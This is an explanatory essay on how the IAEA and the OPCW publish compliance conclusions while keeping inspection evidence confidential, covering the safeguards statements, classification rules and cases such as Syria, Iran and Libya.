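# Public conclusions from confidential evidence: how the IAEA and the OPCW report compliance, and whether international AI assessments could do the same

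## What do the IAEA and the OPCW check, and who sees the evidence?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send inspectors into states to check that governments are complying with two arms-control treaties. The IAEA tracks nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, to check that none of it goes into weapons. The OPCW oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects the chemical industry for signs of new ones. Both organisations publish findings about what states have done but keep most of the evidence confidential, because governments provide it on that condition.

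### What the treaties require

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, divides states into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises not to make or acquire such weapons and must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, inspection and analysis for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

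A non-nuclear-weapon state does this by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Most states have also signed an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activity. At the end of 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, and 137 of them also had additional protocols in force. In the five nuclear-weapon states, inspectors visit only selected facilities, under agreements those governments offered voluntarily.

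The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to every party. Each undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer chemical weapons (text hosted by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament). Parties that already had chemical weapons had to destroy them, and those with production plants had to destroy the plants or, in some cases, convert them to lawful use. Eight states declared stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023. Most inspections now take place at industrial sites, because an ordinary chemical plant may handle the same ingredients as a weapons plant. The OPCW (2025) reports 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at industrial sites.

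### From a declaration to a conclusion

Checking begins with a declaration, a state's formal report of the materials, facilities and activities that the treaty covers. According to the OPCW's summary of the articles, a new party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to submit its first declaration. States must also declare what they discover later. In 2026, the Syrian government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's reported nuclear material left over from a secret programme to the IAEA, as Arms Control Today described in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*.

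The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2020) describes the IAEA's task under a comprehensive safeguards agreement as verifying that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Correctness is easier to verify. If a state lists 400 fuel rods in a storage pond, inspectors can count them. Completeness is harder because inspectors must establish that the state has no other rods elsewhere, and they have no list of undeclared sites to check.

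During an inspection, staff compare the site with the paperwork, measure material, take samples for laboratories and check the seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Officials from the host government may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. Much of the IAEA's evidence also comes from equipment that runs when no inspector is present. In 2025, according to figures the agency showed at a conference in November (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026), it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals.

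A compliance conclusion is what the organisation is prepared to say after comparing all this evidence with the declaration. The IAEA's strongest yearly finding, which it calls the broader conclusion, is that *all* nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. Its weaker finding covers only the *declared* material. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements in force. The agency may therefore report that it found no problem in a state before it has ruled out undeclared work there.

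OPCW findings tend to concern specific things, such as a plant, a tonnage or a sample. By the end of 2023, its Director-General had certified that all 97 declared production facilities had been destroyed or converted to lawful use. In 2024, Ukraine asked for help with an incident involving a toxic chemical and gave the visiting team samples. Two laboratories found CS, a riot control agent, in the samples, but this does not establish who released the gas or whether releasing it broke the Convention.

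### Who finds the facts and who judges them

In both organisations, different people answer those two kinds of question. The professional staff, called the secretariat, gather the evidence and draft the findings. Government representatives then decide whether the facts amount to a breach.

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, decides whether a state has failed to comply. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to fix it and informs the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets up a similar process. If the OPCW's Technical Secretariat has doubts about compliance that it could not resolve with the government concerned, it brings them to the Executive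 Council, which has 41 member states. The Council can demand a remedy, refer the matter to the yearly conference of all parties or, in grave and urgent cases, take it directly to the UN.

The IAEA Statute slightly blurs the division between the inspectors' role and the Board's, since it also makes inspectors responsible for "determining" whether a state complies. But the finding that has consequences is the Board's, and the Board has wide discretion in reaching it. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, points out that non-compliance has no settled definition. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, takes it to mean a material breach serious enough to deserve the Security Council's attention. The Board may act without proof that a state turned nuclear material into a bomb if, taking all the facts together, the agency cannot verify that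 no such diversion took place.

By Carlson's count, the Board had found six states in non-compliance up to 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The list omits South Korea and Egypt, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered their breaches very serious but did not call them non-compliance. Carlson's explanation is that such lapses can come from poor training, weak regulators or misunderstanding, and that all of these were present in both cases. He may well be right, but someone without access to the files cannot easily tell whether that was the reason or the Board was being lenient towards a friendly government. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) recalls that the Board made a further determination in June 2025 about Iran's failure to address safeguards concerns.

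The IAEA Board lifted its finding of non-compliance against Syria when the evidence of the old violation was firmer than ever. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor that it said was a secret reactor, and in 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance. In September 2026 the IAEA sent member states a confidential report. Reuters saw it, and Murphy (2026) gave its findings in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*: the building was "very likely" a reactor, Syria had made fuel for it, and inspectors had found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About a week later the Board resolved that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, in response to the new government's cooperation. Anyone who read only that verdict would have learned little about what the inspectors found.

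### Four audiences for the same evidence

Layered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same evidence. It has roughly four levels, and an earlier episode in the Syrian case involved all of them. In 2024 the IAEA took samples at three places that it linked to the bombed site.

Inspectors and analysts see the most evidence. They know where each sample came from and what the instruments recorded, and they can compare this with the rest of the state's file. They must keep what they see confidential. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last throughout their employment and for five years afterwards, according to the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015).

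The inspected state sees the results next. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, presented them to Syrian officials in Damascus in June 2025. A government usually knows its own sites better than any inspector does, but at this stage it learns what the inspectors have noticed and gets a chance to explain.

Other member states received a written report on 1 September. Such reports can be detailed. One that the IAEA (2026) sent to the Board about Iran quotes the government's letters and gives the dates of the agency's requests for access. But delegates get only the secretariat's account of the evidence, not the instrument readings.

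The public then learned of the results on 8 September, when Grossi told the Board that samples from one of the three places contained many particles of processed natural uranium. He said some of the particles were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. In describing them, he did not name the place or say how many particles were found.

The OPCW also withholds some information from its public reports. Its report on 2024 gives a total of 72,304 tonnes for the more dangerous categories of declared chemical weapons. It names seven of the eight states that declared them and lists the eighth as "a State Party", because that government asked the OPCW to treat its identity as highly protected. Readers can still learn that inspectors verified the destruction of that state's stockpile.

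Confidential information sometimes becomes public, in some cases legitimately. George Baldwin of Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, notes in *Technical Implementation of Nuclear Nonproliferation Cooperation to Complement IAEA Safeguards* that confidentiality binds the IAEA but not the state that supplied the information, so a government may publish its own data whenever it likes. Governments also discuss restricted reports in speeches that they then post online, which is how the European Union's figures for 2025 became public. Official release requires a decision by the Board. In June 2026 Australia's delegate ended a speech by asking the Board to let the agency publish the Safeguards Statement, the short text containing the agency's yearly conclusions (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation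 Report for 2025*, 2026).

### Why governments want secrecy, and why they want an answer

Some of the reasons for secrecy are commercial. A company that makes reactor fuel or pharmaceuticals does not want competitors to read an inspector's notes on its process. Others concern security. A file on a nuclear plant may describe its guards and barriers, or show exactly where the uranium is kept. OPCW inspectors may also enter military sites, and the Convention requires the organisation to protect what it learns there, to be as unintrusive as it can and to request only the data it needs. Secrecy also helps prevent proliferation, because a careless inspectorate could reveal technical details of an enrichment plant or a nerve agent process that would help someone build a weapon.

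Baldwin adds the argument that states would tell inspectors less if they expected their information to be published, which would make the inspectors' conclusions worse. This is plausible, but Baldwin reports it as the standard case for confidentiality and does not test it. These reasons also do not explain everything that is kept confidential. The OPCW withholds the name of the eighth chemical weapons possessor because the state wants it withheld, and it is hard to see what trade secret or plant defence depends on that name. A rule broad enough to allow this can protect a government from embarrassment as well as from harm.

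The same governments need the organisations to publish something. A state that gives up nuclear or chemical weapons is trusting that its neighbours have too, and it cannot inspect them all itself. In *Fundamental Provisions*, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention describes verification as a way to discover violations and to obtain facts that build confidence among the parties. States also benefit from publicising a good result. In November 2026, Gulf News reported that the United Arab Emirates had received the IAEA's highest assurance for a fourth year (Rasheed, 2026, *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*).

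Occasionally, states need more than a published conclusion. Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency to account for each other's nuclear material, and Baldwin credits this direct cooperation with enabling both to join the NPT and accept IAEA safeguards.

### What a reader without access has to go on

Most people have no such arrangement. Baldwin writes that the IAEA releases "a safeguards conclusion, but not the data", so readers who cannot examine the data need another reason to believe the conclusion.

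Outsiders could trust the IAEA's method. The agency describes the kinds of checks it makes and publishes totals for them, which at least shows that the work took place. But the totals measure only how much checking was done. Verifying 24,000 seals gives good evidence about the sealed containers but none about a building the inspectors don't know exists.

A reader can also trust the institution. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids OPCW staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. Rules like these are necessary, but an outsider can't tell from them whether the staff comply. Confidence in the staff's conduct has to come from a record of findings that later evidence confirmed or overturned.

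Governments see more than the public does and would have reason to object to a bad report. Some of them are rivals, and a few can run their own checks with satellites and intelligence services, so their silence is some evidence that a report is sound. Yet most delegations have nothing to compare the secretariat's report with, and those that do may have political reasons to let a weak finding pass or to attack a sound one. No state objected when the Board closed the Syrian case in September 2026. This shows that no government on the Board thought the resolution worth opposing, but not that all 35 had checked the evidence.

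## How does the IAEA turn restricted evidence into a short public statement?

Each spring the IAEA secretariat sends the Board of Governors the Safeguards Implementation Report, a restricted document on the previous year's work. In June the Board normally lets the agency publish the opening parts. The core of the published text is the Safeguards Statement, which covers some 190 states in about two pages using a few fixed sentences. These sentences are worded so similarly that it is easy to miss how much weaker some of their assurances are than others.

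### What goes into a state's file

The IAEA starts with a state's own accounts, much as an auditor would. Libya's safeguards agreement, which the IAEA has published, is typical. Article 7 requires Libya to keep a system of accounts for its nuclear material, and the agency checks the results against its own measurements and observations. The state reports its opening inventory, later changes to it and the design of its nuclear facilities. Under an additional protocol, it also reports related work, such as uranium mining or the manufacture of centrifuge parts.

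Inspectors then make site visits. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) records 2,195 inspections that year, 633 visits to check that facilities matched their declared designs, and 183 complementary access visits. Additional protocols allow complementary access at short notice, including to places where the state has reported no nuclear material. These visits are the inspectors' best chance of finding undeclared work, but there was only one for every 12 ordinary inspections.

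On some visits inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A laboratory then searches the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes, which are heavier and lighter forms of the same element. Enrichment changes the proportions of the isotopes in uranium, so a few particles can show that a plant has handled uranium more enriched than its operator reported. *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* (Kelsey Davenport, 2020) reports 405 environmental samples for that year.

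Analysts in Vienna add satellite images, published material and any other relevant information about the country. They have little else for North Korea, because the agency has carried out no verification there since April 2009. In 2018 they saw signs that a steam plant at the Yongbyon nuclear site had run between late April and early May. The plant serves a laboratory that can separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the analysts reasoned that it had not run long enough for the laboratory to process a full reactor core. The agency added that without access it could not confirm what was happening inside any of the buildings.

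### How analysts evaluate a state

For each state, a team of safeguards staff called the state evaluation group puts the evidence together and plans the checks. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the planning method. The group first works out how the state could obtain enough material for a bomb, for example by diverting plutonium from a declared store or building a secret enrichment plant.

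The group estimates how long each of these paths would take to yield a "significant quantity", roughly the smallest amount from which someone might make a nuclear explosive. For secret plants, it uses a standard model facility so that groups working on different countries start from the same assumptions. Experts from 13 governments and the European Commission helped define this model. A path of two years or less counts as near term, and one of five years or more as long term. Inspectors put more effort into the shorter paths and those that involve the most sensitive material.

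By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. The agency notes that this fit its need to stay within existing resources. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how much checking the method would require if money were no constraint.

At the end of the year, the group compares the state's reports with what inspectors found. If everything matches, the agency can conclude that no declared material has gone missing. To rule out undeclared material, the agency must also have evaluated the state's whole nuclear programme, made complementary access visits where necessary, and dealt with every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency. The secretariat may then draw the broader conclusion if it has found no indication "that, in its judgement,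 would give rise to a proliferation concern".

The words "in its judgement" mean that the agency can report "no indication" of undeclared activity even if its analysts found oddities, as long as they decided that none amounted to a concern. The agency does not tell readers what the oddities were.

Staff of the same department review the evaluations. They completed and reviewed 183 evaluations for 2019, finishing in March 2020. Internal teams also peer-reviewed five states' evaluations, a small share of the total. The extra review is a sensible way to catch what one group misses.

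### What the confidentiality clauses allow

Article VII of the IAEA Statute bars staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties.

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also forbids the agency to publish what it learns under the agreement or pass it to any state, organisation or person. The agency may still give specific information about a state to the Board, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the work requires. It may also publish "summarized information" on the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board so decides and "if the States directly concerned agree".

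That permission covers only information such as how much plutonium a country holds, and the country can veto the release. The yearly conclusions contain no such figures. When the IAEA explained the procedure for its report on 2008, it said that the document would stay restricted unless the Board decided otherwise, and it did not mention the consent of individual states. This difference probably explains why the IAEA publishes its conclusions every year but not the holdings of individual states.

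Article 15 of the Model Additional Protocol also requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include rules for handling information, conditions in staff contracts and procedures for dealing with breaches, and the Board must approve and periodically review it. Article 15 does not give the agency any new permission to publish. When a state brings an additional protocol into force, the agency receives much more information, but the public still receives only the agency's conclusion, which is now based on stronger evidence.

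### What the Board receives and what it releases

The IAEA finishes its Safeguards Implementation Report for a given year by late April or early May of the next. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) is dated 29 April 2020 and marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". A copy with notes by Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, later appeared on a website about arms control law, and it shows the document's whole structure.

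In the report's opening pages, the secretariat asks the Board to "take note" of the report and to authorise the release of Part A, the Safeguards Statement, and Part B, the Background to the Safeguards Statement and Summary. Taking note of a report means receiving it without endorsing it, so the conclusions remain the secretariat's own and the Board decides only whether to make them public.

The Board releases Parts A and B, which end on page 21. The last group of tables in the appendix starts on page 93, so less than a quarter of the document is public. Davenport writes that the agency gave the report to its member states, so governments outside the 35-member Board also see the rest.

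Part B names the states that received each conclusion and explains how the secretariat derives those conclusions. It also gives some of its fullest detail on North Korea, including what analysts saw at particular buildings, probably because this evidence came from satellites and open sources. The promise of confidentiality protects what the agency learns by carrying out a safeguards agreement, which it has not been able to do in North Korea.

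### What each standard sentence leaves open

The secretariat states the broader conclusion in two steps. It first reports that it found "no indication" that the state had diverted declared material and none of undeclared material or activities. "On this basis" it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which is a stronger claim than the finding. Failing to find a secret plant is good evidence that there is none only if the agency would probably have noticed one, and the published text gives no estimate of that probability.

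The figures for complementary access suggest that in most countries this confidence comes largely from desk work. Davenport counts 149 complementary access visits in 2019, of which 33 took place in Iran. That leaves 116 visits for well over a hundred other states with additional protocols, or less than one each on average, so inspectors do not make these visits in every country every year. The number may be adequate, since many of these states have almost no nuclear industry and therefore little to visit.

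The broader conclusion also lets the agency inspect a state's declared sites less, because the agency is more confident that the state has no secret plant to process material taken from them. A mistaken conclusion would therefore lead the agency to collect less evidence in a state where it needed more.

Syria shows that the weaker sentence, that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", does not rule out undeclared nuclear activity. In Part B for both 2018 and 2019, the agency repeated its assessment that the bombed building in Deir ez-Zor was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. A paragraph or two later, it concluded that Syria's declared material had remained in peaceful activities. Both findings can be true because a secret reactor and its fuel do not count as declared material.

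For states that have an additional protocol but not the broader conclusion, the agency adds that its evaluation of possible undeclared activities "remained ongoing". An evaluation can stay open because a government has something to hide or because a small ministry has not sent in its forms, so the phrase does not show how worried the analysts are. In 2019 it applied to Vanuatu as well as to Iran, which had been at the centre of a nuclear dispute for well over a decade.

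India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on specified material, facilities and equipment. The agency's conclusion for them is limited to those items and does not cover the nuclear weapons programmes that all three have.

In the five nuclear-weapon states, the conclusion covered only ten facilities in total for 2024, according to a table by the Japanese nuclear research agency JAEA. These states may withdraw material from safeguards if they follow the terms of their agreements. The statement for 2018 reported no sign of "diversion" in the five states. The one for 2023 reported no sign of "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards" (IAEA, 2024), which describes more precisely what inspectors there can check. Under either wording, material may have been withdrawn lawfully. Part B for 2018 and 2019 adds that France, Russia, Britain and the United States made no lawful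 withdrawals. China is not on that list, so a reader may infer that it withdrew material, although the IAEA does not say so.

In some cases the agency draws no conclusion, which is not an accusation. It has said it draws none for North Korea, where it can't work, or for NPT members that have never brought a comprehensive safeguards agreement into force. There were three such members at the end of 2024, and they were not among the 190 states where the agency applied safeguards.

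### Counting the states for 2024

The IAEA published these totals for 2024:

| Type of agreement | States | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | 75 | *All* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | 61 | *Declared* material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | *Declared* material remained in peaceful activities |
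| Item-specific agreement | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreement with a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | None |

The agency drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states (92 per cent). Only 75 of them, about four in ten, received the conclusion that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use. Morocco was among them for the first time.

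The 15 states without a conclusion had small quantities protocols with the agency, which exempt countries with little or no nuclear material from most routine safeguards procedures. The original 1974 version even suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out checks. JAEA's table lists 14 of the 15 as having no additional protocol. The other state evidently had one, since the IAEA counted 137 states with both agreements and gave conclusions for 136 of them.

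A year earlier the agency had drawn conclusions for all 189 states in which it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The number fell to 175 because the secretariat stopped drawing conclusions for states with the outdated protocol, not because 15 governments started to misbehave.

This change casts doubt on some older conclusions. At the end of 2019, 32 states, including Saudi Arabia, still had the original protocol. All 32 appear in that year's lists of states whose declared material had remained in peaceful activities. The agency now says the protocol's limits prevent it from reaching a "credible and soundly-based" conclusion about such states. Those limits had been in the text since 1974, and the Board had recognised them as a weakness in 2005. For nearly two decades after that, the agency kept publishing its conclusion about states that did not have to submit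 an opening inventory and that it had no right to inspect. The conclusion was accurate in a narrow sense but gave readers almost no assurance.

### Iran and Ukraine in the statement for 2025

In June 2026, when the Board discussed the report for 2025, governments repeated the report's main findings in speeches. The European Union reported 75 broader conclusions and 63 unfinished evaluations. These add up to 138, which is also the number of states that had both agreements in force in mid-2025. The agency again drew no conclusion for states with the outdated small quantities protocol. There were 13 such states in mid-2025. Neither the European Union nor Australia gave the total number of states for which the agency reached a conclusion.

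Iran's position changed sharply between the statements for 2024 and 2025. In the statement for 2024, the agency still counted Iran's declared material as peaceful. This is clear even without the country list, because Iran had no additional protocol in force and no small quantities protocol, so it must have been one of the 31. That statement came out in June 2025, the same month the Board made its further determination about Iran's compliance. For 2025, according to the European Union, the agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. The Australian Embassy in Vienna specified that this included the stockpile of highly enriched uranium.

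The agency's usual wording sorts whole countries into groups. Here the agency identified a particular body of material that it could not vouch for, as well as downgrading from one standard sentence to another. The European Union attributed this to Iran's persistent lack of cooperation.

In their speeches, Australia and the European Union described the finding on Ukraine quite differently. Australia thanked inspectors for work that had enabled the agency "to draw the safeguards conclusion for Ukraine", which sounds like a clean result and gives no sign that the conclusion had weakened. The European Union regretted that the agency had "again" been unable to draw the *broader* conclusion, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some previously declared material. Both accounts are accurate. The agency found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern, but its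 conclusion was weaker than the one Ukraine had received before the full-scale war.

### What stayed in the restricted part for 2019

The leaked report for 2019 shows that what the Board withholds differs from what it releases mainly in giving numbers. In Part B, which is released, the agency says that some national authorities had problems supplying information or giving inspectors access. Part D, which is withheld, gives the figures. Twenty-three states sent no declarations under their additional protocols in 2019, and 16 of them had never sent even an initial one. In each of the previous seven years, more than 30 per cent of states with additional protocols had some problem with their declarations.

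Part D also reports that three states had kept inspectors out of certain areas within declared facilities. The governments said these areas held no nuclear material, but inspectors could not enter them and so could not verify that the facilities were free of undeclared material. The agency resolved one of the cases during the year and reported significant progress on the others. Five more states failed to provide timely access, equipment or services. The agency named none of the eight states in this passage, so even governments with the restricted report could not identify them from it.

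The rest of the restricted text covers equipment, staffing and spending, including an estimate of what safeguards cost in each state. The appendix has tables for every country showing how much nuclear material the state had under safeguards, how many facilities it had, what inspectors did there and how promptly the government sent its reports. Davenport used the document to report that Iran received 432 inspections in 2019, up from 385 the year before. That was about a fifth of the agency's inspections worldwide. This figure would help the public judge the agency's work without helping a bomb-maker or a commercial rival. The amounts of material in each country would be harder to publish, because they could guide a thief and because paragraph 5 gives the state a veto.

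Part C also shows that the agency can draw a broader conclusion about a country without inspecting everything there in person. Japan had one for 2019, although inspectors still could not reach the nuclear material in three wrecked reactors at Fukushima. The agency used remote cameras, radiation detectors and frequent short-notice inspections to make sure that nobody could remove the material unnoticed. Ukraine had one too, although a planned inspection had not taken place at a research reactor in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. The agency explained in a footnote that none of the information it had about Ukraine raised a proliferation concern.

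The Japanese decision seems easy to defend, since other measures covered the gap. The Ukrainian one is harder to assess, because the footnote leaves out what made up for the missing visit. Parts A and B simply list both countries among the states with the broader conclusion, alongside others where inspectors had completed everything they planned.

### Which state lost its broader conclusion in 2019?

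On the summary page of the 2019 report, the agency said it could not draw the broader conclusion for one state that had previously received it, but did not name the state. Rauf wrote "LIBYA" beside the passage on the leaked copy.

No inside knowledge was necessary to work this out. Part B lists every state with the broader conclusion, and a comparison of the lists for 2018 and 2019 gives the answer at once. There are 70 names for 2018 and 69 for 2019, and the only name to disappear is Libya's. Davenport made the same comparison in June 2020. The other lists in Part B account for all the remaining changes in the totals:

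| Group | 2018 | 2019 | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusion | 70 | 69 | Libya left |
| Both agreements, conclusion on declared material only | 59 | 62 | Libya, Benin and Ethiopia joined |
| Comprehensive agreement without an additional protocol | 45 | 44 | Ethiopia left |
| NPT members without a comprehensive agreement | 11 | 10 | Benin left |

The totals alone would have revealed much less. The number of states with a broader conclusion fell by one, which could equally have meant that three states lost it and two gained it. The number of states under integrated safeguards, the reduced inspection regime that follows a broader conclusion, stayed at 67 because Liechtenstein joined the list as Libya left it.

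The agency left Libya's name off a summary page but printed it a few pages later, in the part of the report meant for release, so it was not really hiding the name. The reason was harder to find, because the footnote marked beside Libya's name in Part B is printed in Part C. There the agency says it still could not verify what Libya had told it about the state of some nuclear material at "a location in Libya", which Libya had declared under its additional protocol. Davenport thought unstable security had probably kept inspectors away, which is plausible, though the footnote does not give a cause.

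The same footnote helps explain how the agency could conclude that Libya's declared material had remained in peaceful activities even though it could not verify some of that material. One possible explanation is the type of material. Uranium that is not yet pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment is exempt from most of the accounting under a comprehensive agreement, and states report stocks of it under their additional protocols. If the unverified material was of this kind, the agency may have treated it as a gap in its wider knowledge of Libya's nuclear activities, not in the main accounts.

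Libya did have such uranium. In March 2023 the agency told member states that ten drums of ore concentrate, containing roughly 2.5 tons of natural uranium, had gone missing from a Libyan site. Inspectors later found most of it at the same site, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for* (2023). The 2019 footnote does not specify the type of material or name the location, so it is unclear from the footnote whether these drums were what inspectors had been unable to check four years earlier.

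## How does the OPCW decide what may be published?

The model agreement behind most IAEA safeguards deals with confidentiality mainly in one paragraph. The OPCW has a whole confidentiality annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention and a policy of more than 60 pages. Much of the difference comes from the industry that the OPCW inspects. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the IAEA keeps accounts of only three substances: plutonium, thorium and uranium. Chemical inspectors would have to look for a very large number of substances, often in factories whose owners compete with one another. The main Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle but insisted on protection for their business secrets.

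Greco, writing for an Italian research institute while governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, also saw a danger in too much secrecy. There had been few allegations that IAEA staff mishandled information. The more prominent complaint was that the agency told the public too little, which could weaken confidence in the treaty it was there to support. The convention's negotiators allowed only limited publication.

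### When the Convention allows publication

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* bars the organisation from releasing anything it obtains in carrying out the Convention, with three exceptions. It may publish general information about how the Convention is working, as the Executive Council or the yearly conference of all parties decides. It may publish any information if the state concerned expressly consents. And it may release classified information through procedures the conference has approved, but only as far as the Convention requires.

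The OPCW's exception for consent is wider than the IAEA's, which covers only summarised information about nuclear material and also needs a decision by the Board. A government can allow the OPCW to publish almost all the information it holds about that country. In 2024, at Ukraine's request, the OPCW published its full report on the samples that turned out to contain tear gas, although laboratory results are among the most sensitive information it holds.

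A government can keep nearly everything specific about itself from the public, including declarations it hasn't classified. In guidance for national officials, the OPCW (2008) explained that it releases no information from a member state without that state's consent, "regardless of classification".

### What other governments receive

Governments get much more from the OPCW than the public does. The Annex requires the Technical Secretariat to routinely give every member state the data it needs to be assured that the others are complying. This includes all initial and yearly declarations about chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the civilian chemical industry. It also includes general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification.

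Each OPCW member is entitled to see the other members' declarations and can compare them with trade records or its own intelligence. The Convention has 193 parties, so 192 other governments could notice an omission from any one declaration, though none is obliged to check. The IAEA has no equivalent, since its model agreement forbids it to pass one state's information to another, except for specific details that the Board needs.

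Inspection reports are not among the information that every government must receive. If necessary, the secretariat must process their contents into "less sensitive forms" before sharing them with anyone but the inspected state. A government that wants confidential details for a particular purpose, such as resolving a doubt about a neighbour, normally needs clearance from the Director-General and the agreement of the state concerned. Governments therefore see other states' declarations in full, but see inspectors' findings mostly in summary.

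Under the 2008 guidance, states had to send an official to collect even the confidential documents they were entitled to see. The official made an appointment, went to a designated room with an OPCW identity card and received the papers in front of two members of staff. The fax announcing a document might omit its title, in case that was confidential too. Each state got one copy of papers for a meeting of governments, and OPCW staff were not allowed to make another. The OPCW now also has a secure electronic system, but by the end of 2024 only 66 states had active users registered on it.

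The public can sometimes learn that governments were briefed without learning what they were told. In its record of a July 2025 Executive Council session, the OPCW (2025) noted that the secretariat had briefed members on its checks on the destruction of chemical weapons. The OPCW also noted that the slides were on its external server, but did not include their contents in the record.

### How information gets its label

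Information counts as confidential if the state it came from and refers to says so. It also counts if the Director-General judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the Convention. In its Policy on Confidentiality, which it adopted in 1997 and later revised, the OPCW (2017) sets out four factors for the Director-General to weigh:

- the harm that disclosure could do to a state, a company, an individual, the Convention or the OPCW itself
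- the selective advantage it could give someone, such as a commercial rival
- the need to verify compliance effectively
- the benefit of general information in making the Convention accepted and credible

The first two factors favour secrecy, the last favours openness, and verification can favour either, because inspectors need governments to trust them with secrets but also need to show what they found. A government labelling its own information "could also consider" these factors, so it is free to ignore the case for openness.

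The next decision is how sensitive the information is, and here the policy lists only harm and advantage as the essential factors. There are three levels:

| Level | Effect of an unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would prejudice the Convention or the interests of a state, company or individual | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters; internal working papers |
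| Protected | May cause them substantial damage | Inspection reports; plans for coming inspections; unpublished production methods |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and laboratory results; site plans and photographs; lists of customers |

Declarations appear among the examples for all three classification levels because each government decides how sensitive its own declaration is. Two states with similar chemical industries could therefore choose different labels for much the same facts. The label determines how carefully people must handle a document, but it doesn't limit who is entitled to it. Under a separate rule, even a Highly Protected declaration must go to every member state.

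If a government sends unlabelled information that looks confidential, the Director-General's staff give it a provisional label and ask the government to confirm it. When the secretariat writes a document, the author suggests a confidentiality level and the Director-General makes the final decision. During an inspection, anything sensitive that the host shows without a label counts as Highly Protected until the host decides otherwise. Staff who are unsure must use the strictest level that could apply. These rules are a sensible way to protect a factory's secrets, but they mean doubts and oversights almost always lead to more secrecy.

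The policy defines information so broadly that it includes chemicals carried by dust. Inspectors may therefore have to change their clothes or clean their instruments to avoid carrying away traces of a process that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. If nothing else works, they leave the equipment behind. Plans and photographs that they need only during the visit can stay locked up at the plant. The secretariat then has no copy that it could leak, but its analysts can't consult the originals from their desks if a question comes up later.

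### From a confidential file to a public document

A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state supplying the information sets a time limit when it hands it over. The secretariat can't lower or remove the label on a state's information without that state's written consent, even when the information appears in a document the secretariat wrote. Other member states and senior OPCW staff may ask for a change if they have a clear operational need, but the state that supplied the information must still consent in writing. If that state asks for a change, the OPCW makes it, although the Director-General may first discuss the consequences.

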